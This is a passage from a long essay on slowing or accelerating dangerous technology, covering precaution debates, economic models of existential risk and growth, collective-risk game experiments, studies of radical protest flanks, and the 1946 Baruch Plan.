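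The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power because nobody can prove it safe may burn more coal, which nobody can prove safe either. Likewise, AI developers cannot prove that a more capable system is harmless, and advocates of a halt cannot prove that halting is harmless, because it might delay important medicines. Lovely quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

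The philosopher Daniel Steel has a good reply to the objection that precaution forbids everything. He argues that people should state how serious a harm must be and how much evidence they need before acting, and then apply the same standard to the precaution itself, as a check for response risk. For instance, a rule against any action that might credibly cause human extinction would forbid releasing a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. It would probably allow a five-year delay, since hardly anyone expects a delay of that length to cause extinction, but it might forbid a delay that governments enforced by threatening a nuclear power with war.

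This answers Sunstein's logical objection but leaves a disagreement about values. About 60 million people die every year. Someone who believes AI could soon prevent many of those deaths will want the rule to count them, and will then find even a short delay hard to accept.

### The technoprogressive position

Technoprogressives want to keep powerful technologies and have the public govern them. The sociologist James Hughes made an early case for this in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), arguing that democracies should make technologies that improve the human body and mind both safe and available to everyone. David Wood's *Four political futures* (2015) compares this position with three others. Technosceptics expect progress to slow by itself, technoconservatives want to stop it, and technolibertarians don't want governments to interfere with it.

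Wood rejects a general halt because it would leave people with diseases that further research could cure, and because it would require every country to trust every other to keep the agreement. He shares the technolibertarians' hopes for science and business, and he agrees that political intervention is often clumsy and self-serving. He differs from them mainly in thinking that better politics is worth the effort. He quotes Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted after the 2008 crash that he had been wrong to trust banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

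Inequality is central to Wood's case. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1bn in 2012, while Kodak had 86,000 when its value peaked at $30bn in 1997. Wood concludes that each Instagram employee was about 2,000 times as productive, but his figures give a ratio of about 220, and they measure market value rather than output. Even so, technology can clearly let very few people capture a great deal of wealth. The Technoprogressive Declaration of 2014, which Wood quotes, calls for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education as machines replace jobs.

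The declaration also says that technologies should be both well regulated and universally accessible. These aims are compatible for a cancer treatment but conflict for a machine that can assemble a dangerous virus, because safety may depend on keeping most people away from it. A technoprogressive could reply that everyone should share the benefits, such as the vaccines, while public laboratories keep control of the machine. This would protect people only if the laboratories were accountable, which those at Mayak were not.

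### Libertarians and progressives compared

The two camps are broad, and the table gives only the most common answers.

| | Libertarians | Progressives |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger come from? | Concentrated state power, and controls that make everyone repeat the same mistake | Companies, armed forces and wealthy owners who gain from speed while others bear the risk |
| Whose errors are worse? | Governments', because they bind everyone and are hard to escape | Those of private or secretive groups, because the people they harm cannot vote them out |
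| What must stay stable? | General rules of property and contract, and a world of many independent countries | Democratic control and social protection, and for ecological progressives the natural world |
| What may people break? | Firms, industries and detailed regulations | Monopolies and harmful business models; for radicals, also concentrated ownership |

The libertarian Buterin and the radicals Cremer and Kemp all fear a central authority that watches everyone, which puts them closer to each other on surveillance than to Bostrom. But Buterin would first speed up defensive inventions and keep a temporary pause in reserve, while Cremer and Kemp want the public to consider a ban from the start.

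## Mathematical models of speed and survival

The case for speeding up some inventions or banning others depends partly on whether humanity is more likely to survive if technology advances quickly or slowly. Mathematics can clarify this question.

The best-known model is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They argue that concern for humanity's long-term survival should usually make people want faster progress, even if some inventions are dangerous. In a December 2025 revision, they write that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

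### Adding up the danger

The model starts from the hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(t) dt

The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. This is because the chance of surviving a long period is the product of the chances of surviving each short interval within it. If X is 0.1, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving for good. If X is 1, it has a 37% chance, and if X is infinite, it has none. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero, and to fall fast enough. (The model covers only catastrophes that people cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural ones have a yearly probability below 1 in 870,000.)

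State risk lasts as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because they could destroy cities in any year in which they exist. Let A be the level of technology and Ȧ the speed at which it rises. If the hazard rate depends only on A, we can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

1. Technology takes dA/Ȧ years to rise from A to a slightly higher level, A + dA.
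2. The hazard rate during that time is δ(A), so this small step adds δ(A)/Ȧ × dA to the cumulative risk.
3. Adding up all the steps from today's level onwards gives X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Because Ȧ is in the denominator, doubling the speed over any stretch of technology halves the risk from that stretch. Stopping forever is the worst choice. If technology stays at a level with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. Going backwards would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would later face the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

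Faster progress can still make the near future more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose humanity has to pass through two stages of technology before it reaches safety. At normal speed each stage lasts 50 years, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first and 1% a year in the second.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stage | 50 years | 25 years |
| Cumulative risk X | 0.55 | 0.275 |
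| Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years | 4.9% | 24.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 42.3% | 24.0% |

Someone who mainly cares about people alive today could reasonably prefer the normal speed, while someone who cares equally about all future generations should prefer a faster one. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

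The argument for hurrying also depends on eventually reaching safety. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite and a temporary acceleration makes no difference to long-term survival. It could even shorten humanity's life. A world that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, compared with about 100 years if it rushed to a level where the rate stays at 1%.

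### Danger from the act of inventing

Transition risk comes from developing a new technology, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it with a hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress, Ȧ. Faster progress raises the hazard rate but reduces the number of years needed to cover a fixed stretch of technology, so X over that stretch is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1).

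Suppose that X is 0.2 at normal speed, which gives an 82% chance of survival. Doubling the speed then has these effects:

| ζ | Meaning | X at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Experiments are safer together than one after another | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1 | Each experiment has the same risk at any speed | 0.20 | 82% |
| 2 | Experiments are more dangerous together than one after another | 0.40 | 67% |

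A value of ζ above 1 seems plausible where researchers need time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. If ζ is exactly 1, running the same experiments more slowly does not change their total risk, though forgoing further experiments would reduce it. A temporary moratorium therefore reduces this kind of transition risk only if people use the time to make the later experiments safer.

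*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company might do that. It covers the 18 months in which AI might advance from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance that people lose control during that time. In one plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power keeps growing, so it can then develop the same systems, about a year late, while continuing the safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the company's AI over five years.

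The cumulative risk X falls from 1.39 to 0.08. But the result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The pause also carries risk, because AI systems already in use remain dangerous while it lasts.

### The safest speed

State risk and transition risk probably exist together. If transition risk has ζ = 2, we can write the cumulative risk over a dangerous stretch of technology as

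X = a/s + b·s

where s is the speed compared with today's, a is the state risk at today's speed and b is the transition risk at today's speed. The sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens at s = √(a/b). The table uses two invented pairs of values.

| Speed s | Survival if a = 0.2 and b = 0.05 | Survival if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (permanent halt) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.4% | 44.9% |
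| 1 (today's speed) | 77.9% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 3.9% |

Humanity should double its current speed in the first case and halve it in the second. In the second case, doubling the speed instead of halving it reduces the chance of survival from 45% to 18%. Nobody knows a or b for the real world, so we cannot use the formula to determine which case we are in.

People who want to accelerate sometimes overlook that the safest growth rate could be lower than today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's article about the model, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that the safest rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The article concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the same quoted passage allows that the safest rate may be finite. If it is below today's rate, slowing down would save lives.

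The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. Bostrom and Buterin favour this approach, known as differential development.

### Why richer societies might choose safety

So far nothing in the model explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. They think existential risk might follow the same path as pollution on an environmental Kuznets curve, which rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than extra goods. They call this the existential risk Kuznets curve.

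In their model, A also sets the most that society could consume. Society keeps a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky processes or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ (delta-bar) is a constant. Better technology raises the danger, and giving up consumption lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, which means that if society spent all the gains from a new technology on safety, the hazard rate would fall.

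A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it accepts the danger and gives up no consumption (x = 1). As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose. At some point it starts giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall.

Whether the rate falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth can add only a limited amount to a person's welfare, so safety eventually takes priority and humanity may survive. If γ is 1 or less, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that even the best policy, by their own standards, ends in catastrophe. Most economic estimates of γ are above 1.

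Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The rate rises for about 25 years, then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain would matter if the future is very long, but one badly handled invention could easily outweigh it.

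Safety in this simulation requires society to give up a growing share of its possible consumption. In the long run, the share it keeps falls by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years. People still become richer, because technology improves faster than the sacrifices grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing about severe regulation sooner. Libertarians who argue that wealth brings safety can therefore use the model only if they also accept much stricter rules in future.

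Good policy also weakens the case against speed when the danger comes from inventing. Once society has started to make sacrifices, faster progress can reduce transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). In the simulation β is 2, so this limit is 5 instead of 1. The limit is higher because one safety measure may cover many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new viruses costs the same no matter how many laboratories are operating. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this does not apply to equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

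### When safety follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose the hazard rate is A·x, and that x falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to technology. Safety policies improve on a fixed timetable, in other words. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, then

X = ∫ (1 + t)^(−1.5) dt = 2

and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the integral becomes ∫ (1 + t)^(−0.5) dt, which is infinite. Acceleration has reduced the chance of survival from 14% to zero.

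This is close to the gradualists' worry that institutions adapt slowly. A legislature that needs ten years to understand a new technology will not learn faster because the technology arrives sooner. Some protection, such as vaccines, depends on progress, but much of it depends on treaties, trust and experience, which take time. The real world probably lies between the two versions of the model, and whether speed helps depends on where it lies.

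Biology may already offer an example. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a world in which academic research makes it easier to engineer viruses, while AI, developing separately, eventually provides a defence. Speeding up the academic research would then bring the weapons sooner but not the defence, and many people would die who could have been saved.

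Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. But they cite work arguing that current policy is far from optimal. They also mention an estimate that the world spent about $100m in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. They consider this a great underestimate of the true effort, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation. Even if the true figure were 1,000 times as large, it would be only about 0.1% of output.

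Competition is one likely cause of such a failure. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the model, a commenter argued that states may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar race between firms to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. With more than a certain number of firms in the market, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Mergers or binding commitments can improve the outcome in some conditions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model does not include this problem, because it assumes a planner who chooses the best x.

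### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the Kuznets curve. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers it the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But he objects that consumption drives the risk in the 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, while the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. People who lose interest in buying more goods might pollute less, but an engineered virus would still be just as deadly.

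Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism, and it partly does. In it, technology raises the hazard rate directly unless society gives up a larger share of what it could consume. But they still assume that giving up consumption can always reduce the danger enough. If β were no greater than α, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. In his early version, Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

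Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy notes that the share of research devoted to health has risen, and that American firms have spent much more on complying with health, safety and environmental rules since 1970. These trends fit the Kuznets curve, but they mostly concern dangers that people had already seen. They are weaker evidence that a rich society would pay to prevent something that has never happened, or that money could prevent it. Thorstad's objection therefore still has some force, especially for AI, where people may lack the knowledge to control a system rather than the willingness to pay for it.

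### How much risk prosperity could justify

Other economists ask how much danger people should accept in return for growth. Charles Jones of Stanford treats AI as a gamble that could bring great wealth or extinction. *AI acceleration*, an article in Faster, please! that favours faster progress, reports his finding that most people should be very cautious, because even infinite wealth might not justify the risk. The exception is AI that helps people live longer, since longer lives directly offset the danger of dying.

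Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that society can stop at any time, keeping its wealth and ending the risk. Suppose people today value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile until that figure reaches ten, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, and society accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that period. If γ is 2, it takes only four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

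Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that ζ is 1 in Jones's models. Speed by itself therefore does not change the cumulative risk, which depends on how far society advances before it stops.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach even more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who can choose between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and growth of 30% a year under an AI that has taken over the main decisions. They ask how large a chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth and, if extinction were certain, how far away it would have to be. The table gives their results when the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

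| γ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The paper's text gives 0.0028% for γ = 1.5, but its table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

These results vary enormously depending on a single number. Like most economists, Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, and they conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They also warn that the few people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI may be unusually willing to take risks.

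However, their comparison assumes that the world without such an AI faces no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's criticism applies here, because the alternative to a gamble may itself be dangerous. Suppose the world without AI has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and a well-behaved AI would eliminate it. At a discount rate of 3%, this hazard removes about 3.2% of the future's value, so with γ = 1.5 the planner would accept a risk of about 3.5% instead of 0.28%. That is still well below the 10–25% that Growiec and Prettner say AI industry leaders have mentioned.

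### Clancy on the value of a year of science

Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that a dollar spent on science in general does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then asks whether the spending would still be worthwhile if science also brought forward a "time of perils", in which small groups could engineer deadly viruses.

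In his simplest version, a parent can pause science for a year, which would delay the time of perils by a year. A year of science raises a future person's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The parent cares about a child and a grandchild, but only the grandchild is born late enough to benefit. An extra year of peril threatens both lives, so the parent should pause science only if the yearly risk of death exceeds (0.125% + 0.261%)/2, or about 0.2%. A more realistic model lowers this threshold to 0.13%.

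To estimate the size of the danger, Clancy uses a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) debated existential risks with subject experts. Clancy's results depend heavily on which group is right.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.002% | 0.039% |
| Yearly chance that engineered pandemics end civilisation | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
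| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better, in years of today's total human welfare | 19,000–91,000 | 95–472 |

The experts and the superforecasters both estimate a risk of death well below 0.13%, so ordinary pandemics do not outweigh the benefits of science, but the chance of ending civilisation could. The experts' estimates justify the pause for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than about 500 years of today's welfare. Even the superforecasters' estimates justify it for someone who shares Huemer's hope of another million years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The experts' estimates are also shaky, because only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

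The case for a pause weakens if science can also end the time of perils. In Clancy's main model, faster science starts that period a year sooner but doesn't end it sooner, so it adds a year of exposure. Bringing the end forward by a year as well would leave the period's length unchanged, and bringing it forward by more would shorten it. A pause would also achieve nothing if the dangerous knowledge is already in published papers. In that case, Clancy finds that more science is always beneficial.

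### Political upheaval

All these models compare faster and slower technological development, or compare developing technology with stopping. They barely cover revolutions, collapsing states or new world governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology passes each level only once, unless a shock is severe enough to cause stagnation or recession. Political upheaval could be such a shock.

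Suppose humanity is halfway through a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years and has a hazard rate of 1% a year. The chance of catastrophe over the remaining 25 years is 22%. An upheaval then sets technology back by ten years, leaving 35 dangerous years ahead. If the new political order handles the danger no better than the old one, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%. If it halves the hazard rate, the chance falls to 16%, provided the upheaval itself does no lasting harm.

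The outcome depends mostly on how the new order changes the hazard rate, which none of these models predicts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest because they include institutions, but they study changes within a working economy, such as mergers and regulation. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a low x can represent a strict safety regulator, but the equations don't give the probability that such a regulator would survive a revolution.

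## Experiments on shared danger and disruptive protest

Most of the growth models assume a planner who chooses how much safety to buy for everyone. Real countries and companies choose separately, and each would prefer the others to pay. Economists and psychologists study this problem through experiments in which small groups receive real money and face a shared danger. Other experiments test whether disruptive protest helps or hurts moderate reformers in the same movement.

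### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on groups of six students, who each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their savings with a probability they knew from the start.

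Each player's fair share was €20. The last two columns show how much a player could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Kept on average if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, it made financial sense not to pay. The failures at a 90% risk are more worrying, because everyone would have done better by paying a fair share. The five groups that failed missed the target only narrowly, so their members gave up about half their money and then probably lost the rest.

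### When nobody knows the threshold

These players knew how much their group had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know. They put 400 students in groups of ten, and each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

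When groups needed exactly 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight out of ten succeeded. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, and 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

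The incentives explain why. Suppose a group is about to buy 200 chips, which guarantees safety. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €0.05 in earnings and adds one percentage point to the chance of losing €15, which costs €0.15 on average. On average, that player gains €0.80 and the other nine lose €1.80 in total. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips, holding back the same chip costs the player €15.

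By this arithmetic, cooperation should hold only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested that prediction with five ranges and 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
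| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they may describe the same groups and should not count as separate confirmation.

Barrett and Dannenberg had climate treaties in mind but did not tell the players, and they think the result applies to other thresholds, such as the amount of space debris that would make an orbit unusable. The result gives reason to doubt that voluntary restraint on AI will work, including promises by AI companies to pace themselves. Nobody can say to within 10% how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold. A company that holds back therefore accepts a definite loss for a small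 and uncertain reduction in risk, most of which benefits others.

### Early warnings

Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of warning before AI becomes dangerous. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning halfway through a game of shared risk restores cooperation. The 240 participants played ten rounds in groups of six. Each started with $40 and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group's total payments fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after the fifth round some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

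| What the group knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not help. The precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance because each version had only ten groups. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Groups could have made themselves completely safe by paying $22 each instead of $20, but only two of the ten did.

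Uncertainty reduced payments by about 15% in this game, compared with about half in Barrett and Dannenberg's. The effect may have been smaller because players could see after every round what the others had paid. The unwarned groups also had a good reason not to aim for complete safety, which would have taken every dollar they had. Their expected earnings would have been highest at a total of about $107, close to what they paid.

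Partial restraint also made players partly safer in this game, whereas in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range the first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss. Real dangers may resemble either game. Slowing AI by half as much as safety requires might halve the danger, or it might only delay the same disaster.

### Changing the rules

Communication can help when the target is clear. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports an experiment in which groups of three, seven or eleven people had a known target. A very simple form of communication improved their results, although it did not change the free riders' behavior. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also communicate, but when the threshold was uncertain, they used their pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

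Sanctions have worked better. In *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022) studied 128 groups of six students in Germany and Russia. The threshold was uncertain, so each payment into a common fund made the group a little safer. In some groups, players could also spend up to ten tokens a round on fining one another. The share of groups that bought more safety than would have maximised their expected earnings was 34% without fines and 86% with them.

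The effect varied by country. Grimalda and colleagues found that fines improved safety by 1.37 standard deviations in all-German groups and by 1.35 in mixed groups whose members knew that some of the others were foreign. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. In all-Russian groups the improvement was 0.65, which was not statistically significant. Russians in those groups fined low contributors less than the Germans did and generous ones more, but Russians in mixed groups behaved much like the Germans.

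The threat of fines accounted for much of the added safety, as players spent only 7% of the tokens available for fines. But players earned less on average when fines were possible. Giving up income for extra safety may make sense when the worst outcome is a pandemic but not when it is losing most of an experimental payment.

This is encouraging for people who want restraint without a world government, because the players disciplined one another much as Alanya's fishers did. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend that independent countries enforce agreements among themselves, as they did under the Montreal Protocol by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. However, the players in Grimalda and colleagues' experiment could see exactly what everyone had paid, and nobody could leave the game or refuse a fine. Outside the experiment, an AI company can hide a training run, and a powerful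 state can retaliate if punished.

People also have to choose the better rules. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose between an ordinary dilemma and a "tipping game", in which it pays to cooperate once enough others do. Groups did significantly better when they chose the tipping game, but many kept choosing the dilemma, which would have paid more if everyone had cooperated.

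All these games involved small sums and ended within a single session, and the players were mostly students. No player could gain power over the others by refusing to pay, whereas a state might gain power by refusing to restrain its weapons research, so the games may make cooperation look too easy. But governments can also negotiate for years and have far more to lose, so the games could instead understate the chances of cooperation. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how likely a real treaty is to succeed, and the comparisons between rules are more useful.

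### Does a disruptive faction help moderate reformers?

If people do not adopt better rules on their own, campaigners have to persuade them. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme faction its "radical flank". This faction might make moderate reformers look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement. It is hard to tell from history which happens, because activists sometimes turn to extreme tactics when moderates are already succeeding, so the moderates' success may have caused the radicalism rather than the other way around.

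*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics varied at random. In the extreme version, the climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

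| Attitude to the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group used extreme tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Extreme tactics made the moderates more popular in both experiments, among Republicans as well as Democrats. The effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The activists who used the tactics lost almost a full point of support on the 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment. Support for the wider cause did not change measurably.

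Extreme demands did not have the same effect. For instance, a call to end all fossil fuel use within a year barely changed support for the moderate climate group. This research therefore offers little support for demanding a total ban on AI in order to make ordinary safety rules look mild.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because reading about the two groups in quick succession sharpens the contrast between them. In real politics, opponents also try to convince the public that moderates and radicals are the same people.

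### The Just Stop Oil study

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before and after the protests.

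Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with increases of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the link is causal, it explains about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

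The survey had no control group and coincided with COP27, a United Nations climate summit, which Social Change Lab thinks explains most of a separate rise in support for climate policies. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for those policies, but the link was not statistically significant. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming a little more hostile and sympathisers a little more supportive.

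Other studies broadly agree that extreme tactics can reduce support for the activists who use them, but disagree about whether they harm the wider cause. Simpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which such tactics also reduced support for a movement's aims. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two newer studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the United Kingdom, which found that extreme tactics can alienate people from the activists but found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against net-zero policies, but that its effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were more ambiguous.

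There is therefore little evidence that disruptive protest ruins reform movements, and not much more that it wins new laws. The experiments and the Just Stop Oil survey measured attitudes, mostly within minutes or days, and a rise of a few points in support for a moderate group may never affect a vote in a legislature. None of these studies tested anything like Kaczynski's killings. Social Change Lab suspects that moderates benefit only when the movement is large and the public can easily tell its factions apart. Climate campaigning in Britain fits that description, but newer campaigns about AI probably fit it less well.

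## Historical cases of deliberate restraint

Governments and scientists who tried to hold back real technologies had armies, industries and careers at stake for years, while the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games could lose only a few euros in a single session. The best-documented cases concern nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and genetic engineering. All but the earliest of these efforts worked through existing states and professions. The earliest, an American proposal in 1946, would have put atomic energy under a world authority.

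### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It adapted a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared for the American government in March. It had four main terms:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own and control every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to enrichment plants.
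- Countries could run only harmless activities, and only under the authority's licence.
- Violators would face automatic punishment, which no great power could veto.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls and punishments were working.

International ownership of enrichment plants under Baruch's plan was meant to make cheating obvious. Under an ordinary treaty, an inspector who finds a national enrichment plant has to work out what it is for. Under Baruch's plan, merely possessing such a plant would have been a clear violation (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

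The order of the steps caused more trouble, because whichever side moved first stood to lose badly if the other stopped halfway. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from the Australian minister Evatt, quotes the American offer, which put controls before disarmament. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse on 19 June. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and controls would come later. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have given up its lead on trust. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to outsiders while the Americans still held bombs.

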